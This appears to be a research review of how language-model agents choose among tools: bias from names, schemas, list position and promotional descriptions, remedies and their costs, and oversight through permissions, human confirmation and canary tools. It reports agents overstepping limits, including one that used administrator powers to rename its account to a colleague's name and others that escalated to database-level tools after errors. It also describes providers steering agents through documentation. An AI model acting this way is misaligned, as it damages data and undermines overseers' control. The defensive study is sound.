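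The name `recipient_id` had a stronger effect. When two email tools differed only in whether a field was named `to` or `recipient_id`, all five models chose the one with `recipient_id` only 1% to 10% of the time. Word matching can't explain this, because `receiver` did far better even though the word never appeared in the requests. A more likely reason is that `recipient_id` seems to require an internal ID, such as a customer number, when the model has only an email address. To test this, Li and colleagues gave the corresponding fields of both tools the same descriptions. The models then chose the tool with `to` only 50% to 60% of the time, down from 90% to 99%.

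This supports the advice to describe every field whose name could mislead. It also means much of the penalty for `recipient_id` was a reasonable response to missing information. If courier B asks for a `destination_id` where courier A asks for an `address`, the shop's agent may be avoiding courier B because it has no ID to give.

The best schema can depend on how the user phrases the request. People write a repository's owner and name either separately or as a path such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. Some of the pull-request tools had separate fields for the two, and others had one field for the path. When the request gave the owner and name separately, all five models favoured separate fields. When it gave a path, this preference weakened in every model. GPT's odds of choosing separate fields fell from 46:1 to 7:1, and Qwen switched to favouring the single field by almost 3:1. Models apparently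 favour schemas that let them copy a value from the request without splitting or joining it. The match between request and tool therefore includes a match with the schema, which *BiasBusters* didn't measure.

A misleading field name can also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked. All five models chose the email tool with a `cc` field whenever the user asked to copy someone in, even if that tool came second. But when its recipient field was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, apparently to avoid `recipient_id`, they chose the other tool, which had no `cc` field and so could not copy anyone in.

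### Names and position

A tool's name usually affects selection less than its documentation does, but the effect of the name is hard to predict. In the issue task, GPT chose tools on `github-server` over those on `pygithub-server` in more than 95% of trials, while Gemini mostly chose those on `pygithub-server`. A provider who renamed a server to get more calls from one of these models would lose calls from the other. Scrambling names in *BiasBusters* had similarly erratic effects.

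Names can still matter. Qi and colleagues found that errors more than doubled when an equivalent tool with a different name replaced a familiar one. Their test measured whether the model still called a suitable tool. Li and colleagues offered two or more suitable tools with plausible names, so no familiar tool was missing.

When only the names differ, models usually choose by position, which is why all five nearly always took the first of two order-placing tools. Qwen always picked the first of these two whichever field differed, even the schema, although it strongly preferred one schema when choosing among three tools. A test with only two tools can therefore make a model seem indifferent to text that influences its choice in a longer list.

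Real tools usually differ in several ways at once, so Li and colleagues created pairs of email tools that differed in all four fields. They tested every combination of versions and positions, using 1,600 trials per model. The schema had the largest effect for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, with coefficients between 3.92 and 4.50. For Qwen, the description mattered slightly more (3.40, against 2.79 for the schema). Claude's estimates were too imprecise to rank.

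In the same test, coming first had a coefficient of between 0.71 and 2.46 for the four models with precise estimates, or odds of between 2 to 1 and 12 to 1. The coefficients can be added together, so they also show what happens when two influences favour different tools. Suppose a tool with the preferred schema comes second, with a schema coefficient of 3.92 and a position coefficient of 2.46. The difference of 1.46 still gives odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the second tool, or 81% of choices.

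Praise can also outweigh position. In Wang's study, nano picked a tool with all four kinds of praise 98% of the time when it was listed second, and picked a plain listing in first place 76% of the time. For mini, the two advantages were about equal, at 82% and 86%. In an exploratory test with five tools, three of the four models picked the promotional one every time, regardless of its position. Claude picked it 47% of the time, more than twice the 20% expected by chance.

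Position bias can change direction within a single model. Nano strongly favoured the first of two identical listings. But when one tool was praised but had a numeric limit too low for the job, and the other tool could do it, Nano favoured the second listing by 71 percentage points. Wang doesn't establish why. The model may default to the later listing when the two are hard to compare. Because the direction can change, the shop can't measure position bias once with identical tools and then subtract it from every other result.

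### Why two studies disagree about parameters

Scrambling parameter descriptions had the smallest effect of any change in *BiasBusters*, while Li and colleagues found that changes to parameter schemas had the largest. The most likely reason is that the two studies changed different things. *BiasBusters* scrambled the parameter descriptions but kept the parameters' names, types and structure. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure, and in most of their comparisons the parameters had no descriptions.

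Both results can be true. A model can do without a sentence explaining that a field called `city` takes a city, but a sentence explaining that `recipient_id` takes an email address may be decisive. In *BiasBusters*, the scrambled sentences may have been largely redundant because the names were clear enough. The favourites that survived when *BiasBusters* scrambled everything else fit this explanation, since the parameter names were still readable.

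The designs also differ in whether every tool got the same change. The *BiasBusters* test scrambled the parameter descriptions of every tool in a group, so no tool gained an obvious advantage. Li and colleagues gave some tools one version and the rest another, and that contrast can lead the model to favor or avoid a tool. *BiasBusters* also scrambled the description of one popular tool, which is closer to Li and colleagues' design, and this had a large effect.

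The measures and tools aren't comparable either. Total variation distance measures how far the shares moved in any direction, while a logit coefficient measures how strongly the model favours one version. The first study used real APIs that differed in several fields, so the model could still use names and descriptions when the parameter descriptions were useless. The second used nearly identical tools, which left the model little else to base its choice on. However, the schema effect also appeared when all four fields varied, so the tools' similarity can't be the full explanation.

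This reconciliation is an inference, because nobody has tested both kinds of change on the same tools and models. Differences between the models could also explain part of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 reasoned briefly before each call, while the models in the 2026 study did little or no reasoning. A model that reasons first might work out that a `recipient_id` field in a tool for sending email probably accepts an email address, but it might equally remain unsure. Until someone repeats the test with reasoning enabled, the 46-to-1 odds apply only to agents that do little or no reasoning before calling a tool.

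### Exposure in training

A model may also favour a tool because it has seen it often in training. *BiasBusters* tested this by further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification API. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text as blog notes, how-to guides, troubleshooting lists and other documents of just over 1,000 words each. Every document mentioned the API frequently and repeated or paraphrased its description.

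Before the training, the model chose this API for 0.6% of requests, or about 3 in 500. The share rose to 12.2% after a third of the training and 12.8% by the end. The prompts and settings stayed the same, so the increase must come from the training. The final share was still well below the 20% the API would get if the model treated all five tools equally, so in this case one-sided training mostly gave calls to a tool the model had been ignoring.

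The early plateau suggests that more of the same text would have added little. The experiment covers only one API, one small model and one group of tools, and the researchers report no comparison with a model trained on unrelated text. Some of the change could be a side effect of any further training, but that probably doesn't explain most of it, because the model shifted towards the same API that appeared in the text. The training text also repeated the wording that the model later saw in its prompt, which differs from the exposure a courier gets through thousands of customer reviews and news stories.

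If exposure strongly influenced existing models, older APIs might be called more often, because people have had more time to write about them. In the benchmark, older APIs received slightly fewer calls, but the correlations, between −0.14 and −0.20, were not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, because age is a poor proxy for the number of mentions in the training data, which outsiders usually can't count.

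The shop can look for signs of exposure by removing the tool list and asking the model to book a courier, as Qi and colleagues did with other tasks. If the model keeps inventing a call to courier A, it probably learned that preference in training. If it doesn't, the shop can restore the list and swap the descriptions, schemas and names, one field at a time, between courier A and the courier with the fewest bookings. If the 60% share moves with a field, that field is a cause. If no single swap moves it, the fields may be reinforcing each other, for instance by repeating the company's name, and the shop has to swap them together.

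## Correcting biased selection

Once the shop knows why courier A gets 60% of its parcels, it still has to decide what share courier A should get. That depends on the shop's aims, and a remedy that serves one can work against another.

### Equal shares, the best courier or the customer's choice

Equal shares suit a marketplace of equivalent tools, but the shop probably wants the courier with the best record on price and delivery. A customer may also have a preference, such as "anyone but courier C", which should override both rules.

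These aims conflict when the couriers differ. If courier A charges $4 and the other four charge $6, splitting parcels equally costs the shop an average of $5.60 per parcel, $1.60 more than always booking A. A random draw that includes courier C could also pick it for the customer who ruled it out.

### Shuffling the candidate list

Randomising the order of the list gives every tool the same chance of appearing in a favoured position. Without it, the imbalance can be very large. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered GPT-4.1 two identical tools. The model correctly called the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6% (it sometimes called both). With a random order, each tool would be called correctly in about 47% of cases. Shuffling would not make the calls more accurate, so the model would still make a correct call in only about 81%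 of cases.

Shuffling the order of the tools doesn't remove a model's preference for a particular tool. Suppose a model prefers courier A's text to courier B's by 3 to 1, and the first place to the second by 7 to 1. Under the conditional logit model these odds multiply, so A gets 95% of the calls when it comes first (21 to 1) and 30% when it comes second (3 to 7). With shuffling, A gets about 63% of the calls overall instead of half.

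When only one tool is correct, a developer can improve individual choices by asking the model several times with the tools in different orders and taking the most common answer. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that this raised the accuracy of models answering multiple-choice questions about audio. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studied models that grade text, balancing the order detectably improved agreement with human graders in only 8 of 12 comparisons, those where the model's position bias was strongest. Voting would be the wrong remedy when the tools are equivalent, because it averages out the effect of position but still sends the request to whichever tool the model otherwise prefers.

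### What shuffling costs

Shuffling tools can multiply the bill by disrupting prompt caching, in which a provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt matches exactly from the first token. Any reordering breaks the match from that point on. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cached input can cost about a tenth of the normal price. Tool definitions come before the system prompt and messages in Claude's prompts, so Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* warns that changing them invalidates the whole cache.

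Suppose the shop's tool definitions and instructions take up 20,000 tokens and a task takes ten steps. With a fixed order, the shop pays full price for them once and a tenth of that nine times, which equals 38,000 tokens at full price. If it reshuffles the tools at every step, it pays full price for 200,000 tokens, over five times as much. These figures leave out the conversation itself and any charge for storing text in the cache. In a simulation for *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), the cache hit rate over 30 turns was 84% with a stable start to the prompt and 22% when the tool list kept changing.

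The shop can avoid most of this by choosing an order at the start of each conversation and keeping it. Conversations can still share a cache if there are few enough orders. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default cache lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at no extra cost each time the application uses the cached text. With one new conversation a minute, each of the five rotations of the couriers comes up about every five minutes, and each of the 120 orders about every two hours. Rotation is therefore much cheaper than full shuffling, and it balances the couriers' places in the list just as well.

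Tools that the model finds through tool search are an exception, because Anthropic adds their definitions to the conversation instead of the start of the prompt, which leaves the cache intact. An application that runs its own search and adds definitions the same way could shuffle the results first.

Developers should check the number of cached tokens after any such change, because breaking the cache produces no error. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 caching defects fixed in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them were noticeable only in the cost, speed or usage figures. Fifteen came from programs that rebuilt the start of the prompt in a different order or form on each call, and one of these raised costs by about 75%.

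### Filtering the list, then drawing at random

For equal shares, *BiasBusters* offers a remedy that also removes the main model's preferences between tools:

1. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the candidate list and returns only the tools that can serve the request.
2. A program draws one of these tools at random, with an equal chance for each.
3. The chosen tool replaces the list, and the main model continues with that tool alone.

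The filter relies on models often being good at recognising which tools can do a job, even when they choose unfairly between them. The researchers tested it on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Precision is the share of kept tools that were suitable, recall is the share of suitable tools that the filter kept, and an exact match means it kept all the suitable tools and no others.

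| Suitable tools | Requests | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 1.000 | 0.772 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.535 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.886 | 0.690 |

At this precision, only about 11 of the roughly 3,000 tools kept couldn't do the job, so the draw will very rarely pick one of them.

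The remedy also greatly reduced bias, measured as total variation distance from equal shares. The score fell from 0.338 to 0.108 for tools, from 0.422 to 0.079 for places, and from 0.380 to 0.094 for the two combined. The researchers don't name the model behind these averages, but the scores before the remedy are close to those of GPT-4.1 mini, whose choices they plot before and after the change.

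Some bias remains, since chance alone would give a score of about 0.04. Part of it may come from the weather tool that the main model seemed to have trouble calling. The remaining position bias probably comes from the filter, because the main model receives only one tool and can't favor tools listed earlier.

### When the filter makes the choice

The filter is weakest when two tools are suitable. For those 300 requests, it never kept an unsuitable tool, but it kept both suitable ones for only 163. Its recall corresponds to 137 lost suitable tools in total, so it lost exactly one in each of the other 137 requests (about 46%). In those requests, the random draw had only one candidate, so the filter determined which tool was selected.

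The tools' shares stay equal if the filter drops each tool equally often. If it always drops the same tool, the other tool gets all 137 of those requests and half of the remaining 163, or 73% of the total. Precision and recall are the same in both cases.

The researchers take the filter's high average recall as a sign that it is not biased, though they acknowledge in an appendix that a biased filter would let bias persist. Bias would appear as differences in recall between tools, which an average can hide. They don't report recall for each tool, so the filter may well favour some tools over others. It is a language model reading the same names and descriptions, and there is no obvious reason why these wouldn't bias it.

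A developer can check the filter for bias by recording how often it keeps each suitable tool. If it keeps courier A for 99% of requests and courier E for 75%, the draw can't correct the difference. For a small, stable set of tools, it is simpler to have a person decide once which tools are equivalent and skip the filter. The filter is more useful in a marketplace where the tools keep changing.

The method also adds a model call, and replacing the list for each request breaks the prompt cache, as shuffling does. A task with several steps may need a new draw for each kind of tool. The researchers measured the filter's lists and the resulting shares, but not whether agents completed as many tasks as before.

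### Neutral descriptions

If courier A's wording gives it an advantage, the shop can rewrite all five descriptions in a standard form. Providers have little reason to tone down their own descriptions because, as Wang points out, each provider gains by adding praise whatever its competitors do, even though none of them gains if they all add it.

Wang tested a standard format on the pairs in which the praised tool's numeric limit was too low for the request. Nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the descriptions were in prose, 75% when the limits were in separate fields beside the sales text, and 88% when the sales text was removed. For mini, the fields alone made no clear difference, but removing the sales text added 13 percentage points. Nano had done nearly as well with prose when neither description contained praise, so the format helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise.

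Other measures aimed at sales language had uneven results in an exploratory part of the study. Labelling the promoted tool "Sponsored" lowered its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models but hardly affected DeepSeek-V3. A system-prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points, so telling the agent to be fair is not a reliable correction.

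Standard descriptions help a model find the capable tool, but they may not make it choose equivalent tools equally often. Models rely more on list order when tools look alike, so anyone who standardises descriptions also has to rotate the list. Wang recommends both measures for tool registries, along with keeping sales text away from agents, but hasn't tested the three together. None of the studies discussed here had an independent person write the descriptions of equivalent tools and then measured the bias again. The closest evidence is from *BiasBusters*, where swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools made Gemini's choices more even.

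### Records of reliability and cost

A neutral description can still be wrong about how well a tool works. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't solve this, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They propose, but didn't test, giving agents records of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected from many agents by a trusted third party or a decentralised system.

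Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, tested a related system that ranks tools with this formula:

score = 0.75 × match with the request + 0.15 × past results + 0.10 × catalogue quality

The score for past results estimates how likely a tool is to work for this kind of request, with a bonus for tools the system has little data on. It changes after every call, and older results gradually lose weight. With the chosen setting, a result has less than half its original weight after 14 more calls to the same tool.

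In a simulated outage, 30% of the tools that the test requests needed stopped working and stayed down, though the most frequently needed ones were exempt. These were the results over the next 3,000 requests:

| Method | Picked a tool that was down | Picked the right tool and it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Same system without feedback | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| Full system | 2.9% | 82.1% |
| Exclude a tool for good after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
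| Try up to three tools per request | 19.1% | 82.9% |
| Update the ranking by training in batches | 6.1% | 79.5% |

Chen and Liao's main comparison is with an older search system that picked a failed tool 86.2% of the time. The same system without feedback is a fairer baseline, and successful choices rose by 3.4 points over it. Two simple rules did about as well. One of them excludes a tool after a single failure, which was easier in this test because no tool ever recovered, but with real couriers it would eventually exclude almost all of them.

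The catalogue score brings back some of the bias that records should remove. It is higher for tools from official listings and tools with longer descriptions, so a courier with a short description is at a disadvantage before anyone has used it.

Records also depend on past choices. If the agent never books courier E, the shop learns nothing about E, and the lack of evidence hides the agent's old preference. The shop has to send each courier a few parcels now and then to keep its records current. It should also keep separate records for different kinds of job, since a courier can be reliable within the country and poor abroad. *RSure-Agent* (2026) uses 10,795 past calls to score reliability by task type and tool configuration for an agent that analyses satellite and aerial images. It uses the scores to check tools' results, not to divide calls fairly.

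Chen and Liao's test used the ranking to select tools rather than letting a language model choose, so it doesn't show whether an agent would use success rates and costs correctly if the shop included them in the candidate list. Wang's exploratory tests come closest to answering that question. Star ratings lowered the promoted tool's share by 13 to 42 points across five models, so such information can influence a choice, but the ratings were not records of real performance or cost.

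### Routing rules and training

The shop can take the decision away from the model by replacing the five courier tools with a single `book_courier` tool whose code picks the courier. The code can first remove couriers that the customer has ruled out or that can't carry the parcel, and then rotate among the rest, pick the cheapest or use the records to choose. An optional field lets the model pass on a customer's preference. The model can no longer favour a courier because of its description or position in the list, and the tool list stays the same, which keeps the prompt cache intact.

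*CacheRouter* (2026) tested part of this arrangement. Its main model always sees the same core tools, while a separate model finds and runs the less common ones. In a prototype, 91% of input tokens came from the cache over 55 requests and 95% over a 30-turn conversation. But the paper didn't measure bias, and a second model that chooses tools could have its own biases. A rule in ordinary code can't develop a bias toward certain wording, but it can preserve its programmer's poor decisions, and someone has to know in advance which tools are equivalent.

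Training is the least practical remedy for most developers, and there is little evidence that it works. *BiasBusters* showed that training on text about one tool can increase a model's preference for it, but didn't test whether balanced training would make the model choose tools equally often. The researchers who studied bias over several turns reduced it, but they needed access to the model's neurons. Qi and colleagues found that methods for reducing tool errors can stop working when the tool list changes, so a developer who tries training should test the model on tools that weren't used in training.

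### Picking a remedy

The shop should first write down its aim and then check whether code can make the choice. If the model has to choose, the shop can use the separate bias scores for tools and places to decide what to try. If only the score for places is high, it should use rotation. If the score for tools is high, it should try neutral descriptions, then filtering and drawing if those don't help. After any change, the shop should repeat the bias test on new requests and compare task completion and cost with the old version.

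| Aim and situation | Remedy | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, couriers known in advance | One booking tool whose code takes turns | Completed bookings are uneven, for instance because one courier's calls keep failing |
| Equal shares, bias only from list order | One of five rotations per conversation | The score for tools is high, or cached tokens drop sharply |
| Equal shares, tools that keep changing | Filter, then draw at random | The filter drops one suitable tool more often than the others |
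| Capable tool, misleading sales text | Standard descriptions with limits in separate fields, plus rotation | The agent still picks tools whose limits are too low |
| Best courier by results | Recent records used by code, with occasional trial bookings | Bookings continue after a courier starts to fail, or some couriers have no recent records |
| Customer's preference | A field in the booking tool that the code must obey | The courier booked is not one the customer would accept |

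## Keeping a tool-using agent reliable and under oversight

If the shop's agent sends too many parcels with courier A, the parcels still arrive, but other wrong choices do more harm. An agent can pick a tool that spoils the rest of a task, or one that does the job but could cause wide damage if something goes wrong.

### How errors add up over a task

Suppose the agent makes the right call 98% of the time and a task takes 20 calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

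0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An agent that is wrong once in 50 calls makes at least one wrong call in a third of its tasks. To complete 95% of its tasks without a wrong call, it would have to get about 99.7% of its calls right.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this formula "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Real calls aren't independent, so the true success rate can be lower or higher than 67%.

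An agent's accuracy can be lower than 98% in a long task because that figure usually comes from tests on single requests, while an agent in a long task works with the results of its own earlier calls. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a wrong ID, persists because later steps reuse it. If the agent looks up the wrong Sam, every later call can be correct in itself and still go to the wrong person. Errors already in the prompt can also lead to new ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Its researchers read annotated failures on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% (GAIA), 33% (WebShop) and 48% (ALFWorld) resembled this pattern. These are rough estimates because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion. An agent's tendency to reuse earlier tools can add to these errors.

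The success rate can be higher because errors cluster. In the extreme case, the agent gets every call wrong in 2% of tasks and every call right in the rest, so it is right on 98% of calls and succeeds at 98% of tasks. A wrong call also doesn't have to make the task fail. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its wrong calls in time, the 67% success rate would rise to 82%.

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted unsuitable tools in agents' tool lists and measured how often agents that called one recovered by switching to a correct tool. Agents completed the task in 52% of runs where they switched, compared with 16% where they didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 switched in 82% of the runs where it called a planted tool, though there were only 11 of these, and Llama 3.1 8B switched in 18%. Stronger models recover more often and are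 also better at the tasks, so recovery can't explain the whole gap between 52% and 16%.

### Early mistakes that nobody corrects

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

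The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time. A language model, Claude, also did the annotation. The researchers compared its annotations with human labels for 88 runs. In 37 of them, Claude placed the start of the trouble before the step people had marked as decisive. The two steps needn't match, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

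In one run from another collection, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Restarting that agent from an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Restarting can also do harm, because an agent may repeat a completed action, such as a payment. Programs usually prevent double payments by giving each request an identifier, but an agent rewrites its request after a restart and may word it differently. This is another reason for the refund tool's code to check for earlier refunds on the order.

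### Taking a more powerful tool than the task needs

The agent in the chat could rename an account only because it had an administrator's powers. Many tools that can serve the same request differ in how much they let the agent change. Suppose the shop's agent has to correct the address on one order. `update_order_address` changes only that field, while `edit_database` can change any record the shop has. Both would work, but a wrong argument to `edit_database` could damage other customers' data.

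In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) define over-privileged selection as an agent using a more powerful tool before it has ruled out a weaker one that would do. Their benchmark for it, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Each of the six is enough to complete the task, which two language models and then human reviewers checked. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. The standard tools do this through the normal personnel process, with its checks and audit log, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database.

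The standard tools at first return a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool within five turns, before trying all three standard ones. A second measure counts how many standard tools it tried first. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones in 9.7% of scenarios, almost always after an error. It had tried no standard tools in 5 of these scenarios, one in 13, and two in 35.

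### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether labels help by running the same scenarios on eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They labelled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10, for example "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". They also tried instructing the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure.

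The table shows two measures, both as percentages. Premature escalation is the main measure from ToolPrivBench. Safe completion is the share of scenarios that the agent completed without using a powerful tool.

| Model | Premature escalation: no label | Label | Label and instruction | Safe completion: no label | Label | Label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
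| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |

Without labels, the rate of premature escalation ranged from 1.5% to 38.4% on the five hosted models (the first five rows). Two of the three small models that the researchers ran on a laptop had much higher rates. Labels lowered the rate by 3.3 to 19.3 percentage points on every model except Claude, whose rate was already near zero.

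The fall in premature escalation overstates the benefit of labels, because they mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one standard tool, got an error and turned to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once before using the same powerful tool, which no longer counted as premature escalation. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked. Across all scenarios, labels cut this model's premature escalation by 19.3 points but raised delayed escalation by 15.1.

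Safe completion is therefore a more informative measure for developers, though it can also mislead. Claude scores low because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, as a cautious employee might. Llama improved partly because it completed fewer tasks, as labels reduced the share it completed by any means from 82.0% to 45.2%.

The content of the label matters. When Parkinson and colleagues added a note about response times instead, premature escalation didn't fall for any model, and for DeepSeek's it rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. Even irrelevant text in a description can change what an agent does. In a smaller test on two Qwen3 models, labels still helped when 30% of the costs were random numbers.

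The rates depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.9% in the later study. Parkinson and colleagues also ran each condition only once, and their labels separated the standard and powerful tools perfectly, whereas labels written for real tools will be less clear.

Because most escalation follows an error, the shop could have its application retry temporary failures before the agent sees them. Neither study tested this, but two of the local models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios when there were no errors.

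### Labels and enforced permissions

Unlike a label, which an agent can ignore, a permission enforced outside the model holds whatever the model does. If the shop's agent has no access to `edit_database`, no failure or misleading description can lead it to use that tool. Parkinson and colleagues mention several systems for enforcing such permissions, including Progent, which applies rules to tool calls, and AgenTRIM, which limits the tools an agent has at each step. They didn't test any of them together with labels.

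An agent that sometimes needs a powerful tool must have permission to use it, so permissions alone can't stop the agent from using it unnecessarily. The shop should first remove every tool the agent never needs. It can then label the powerful tools that remain and instruct the agent to retry failed calls at the same level of power, which can prevent some of the unnecessary use.

Permissions can also cover only part of what a tool does. The refund tool could issue refunds of up to $50 by itself and pass requests for larger ones to a colleague. The limit belongs in the tool's code, because the model may not follow a limit that appears only in the description.

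### When an outsider writes the documentation

Whoever writes a tool's documentation influences what the agent does. This is harmless when the shop writes its own, since the shop wants the agent to choose well. But the documentation for a tool from an open registry is written by its provider, who may earn money from each call. *BiasBusters* cites several studies showing that providers can deliberately steer an agent's tool choice. Even small edits by honest providers can shift an agent's choices, so the shop can't rely on the wording alone to tell whether the steering is deliberate.

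Privilege labels have the same problem. A provider who wants more calls has a reason to label a tool as less powerful than it is. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels must come from a source that the planner's input can't change. MCP already lets servers attach hints about a tool's effects, but the researchers found no study of whether agents use them. The shop should write its own labels and treat a provider's hints as unverified claims.

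The danger doesn't end when the shop approves a tool. An MCP server can return different text tomorrow. Five safeguards reduce the risk.

Before connecting a tool, a person should review its documentation and compare it with the code or with trial calls. The reviewer should also ask why the tool needs each input. For example, a tool that books a courier needs an address but not the customer's order history.

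The shop should then pin the version it approved by storing the name, description and schema and sending the agent this copy instead of whatever the server returns. The provider can still change its code, so the stored documentation can become wrong. If the shop runs the server itself, it can pin the code as well.

The application can check at every connection whether the server's text still matches the stored copy. If it doesn't, the application should alert someone and block the tool until a person has read the change. Many changes will be harmless corrections, but a new required field or a wider purpose deserves a full review because the tool may now do more than the shop agreed to.

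The shop should apply least privilege to the tool as well as to the agent. A tool that tracks parcels needs a key with read access to tracking data and nothing else. If the tool's provider later turns out to be careless or dishonest, the key's narrow permissions limit the damage.

A person should confirm actions that nobody can undo, such as large refunds, deletions and messages to many customers. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per task, and two of them are irreversible, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. About 4% of tasks then include an irreversible mistake. A person who catches nine in ten of these mistakes reduces this to 0.4% and checks only two calls per task. If people had to approve all 20, they would probably approve them without reading. The application should show the person the actual arguments, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

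### What an overseer can see

An overseer can read the call an agent made and any reasoning it wrote first, but neither reliably includes why it chose that tool. A preliminary look at the models' reasoning in *BiasBusters* suggested that they often didn't explain this. If the shop's agent writes "I will book a courier" and then calls courier A, the record doesn't show why it chose A. Even when an agent does write a reason, it might not be the real one.

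Canary tools, the planted tools in the study by Anand and Chattaraj, are a way to find out more from behaviour alone. Each is a copy of a real tool with one particular flaw, so the copy an agent calls indicates what it overlooked. The researchers tested eight models on 120 tasks, with 12 real tools and canaries of six types. These are the shares of tasks with a given type in which the agent called it:

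| Flaw in the canary | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claims about its powers | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Access to private resources, with an unstated need to log in | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Too narrow, such as weather for one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Returns stored, possibly outdated data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Marked with an old date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
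| Requires an input the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

The hosted models avoided most of the flaws but often chose tools with exaggerated descriptions. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of the ordinary converter. Overall, 31% of GPT-4.1's calls in an average task went to canaries, compared with 29% for the small Qwen3-8B and 1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

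The diagnosis is less certain than the table suggests. A model can't tell from a description that a claim is false, so choosing the tool that promises more isn't always poor reasoning. It also can't notice a login requirement that the description omits, although it can notice that a tool accesses private resources. The results depend, too, on which other tools are in the list. When the researchers put all six types in every list, the share of calls sent to canaries fell from 18% to 12% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 29% to 71% for Qwen3-8B. The tasks came from templates by a single author, and the tools returned invented data.

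The shop can still use the method as a quick check before launch. It could add a tool called `advanced_create_refund` to a test copy of its system, give it grand claims and wider access, and see whether the agent chooses it over the existing tools. If so, the shop has a reason to look for similar claims in its real tool descriptions and to remove tools with broad access.

### Signals inside the model

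Two studies from 2026 looked inside the model for signals that its next tool call might be wrong. Both scored these signals by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong call as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (May 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues predicted wrong tool calls from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states for a few requests that need it, then compared the hidden state for each new request with these averages. The call was more likely to be wrong when the new hidden state was about equally close to the averages for two tools. Predicting errors this way gave an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.78 on four models.

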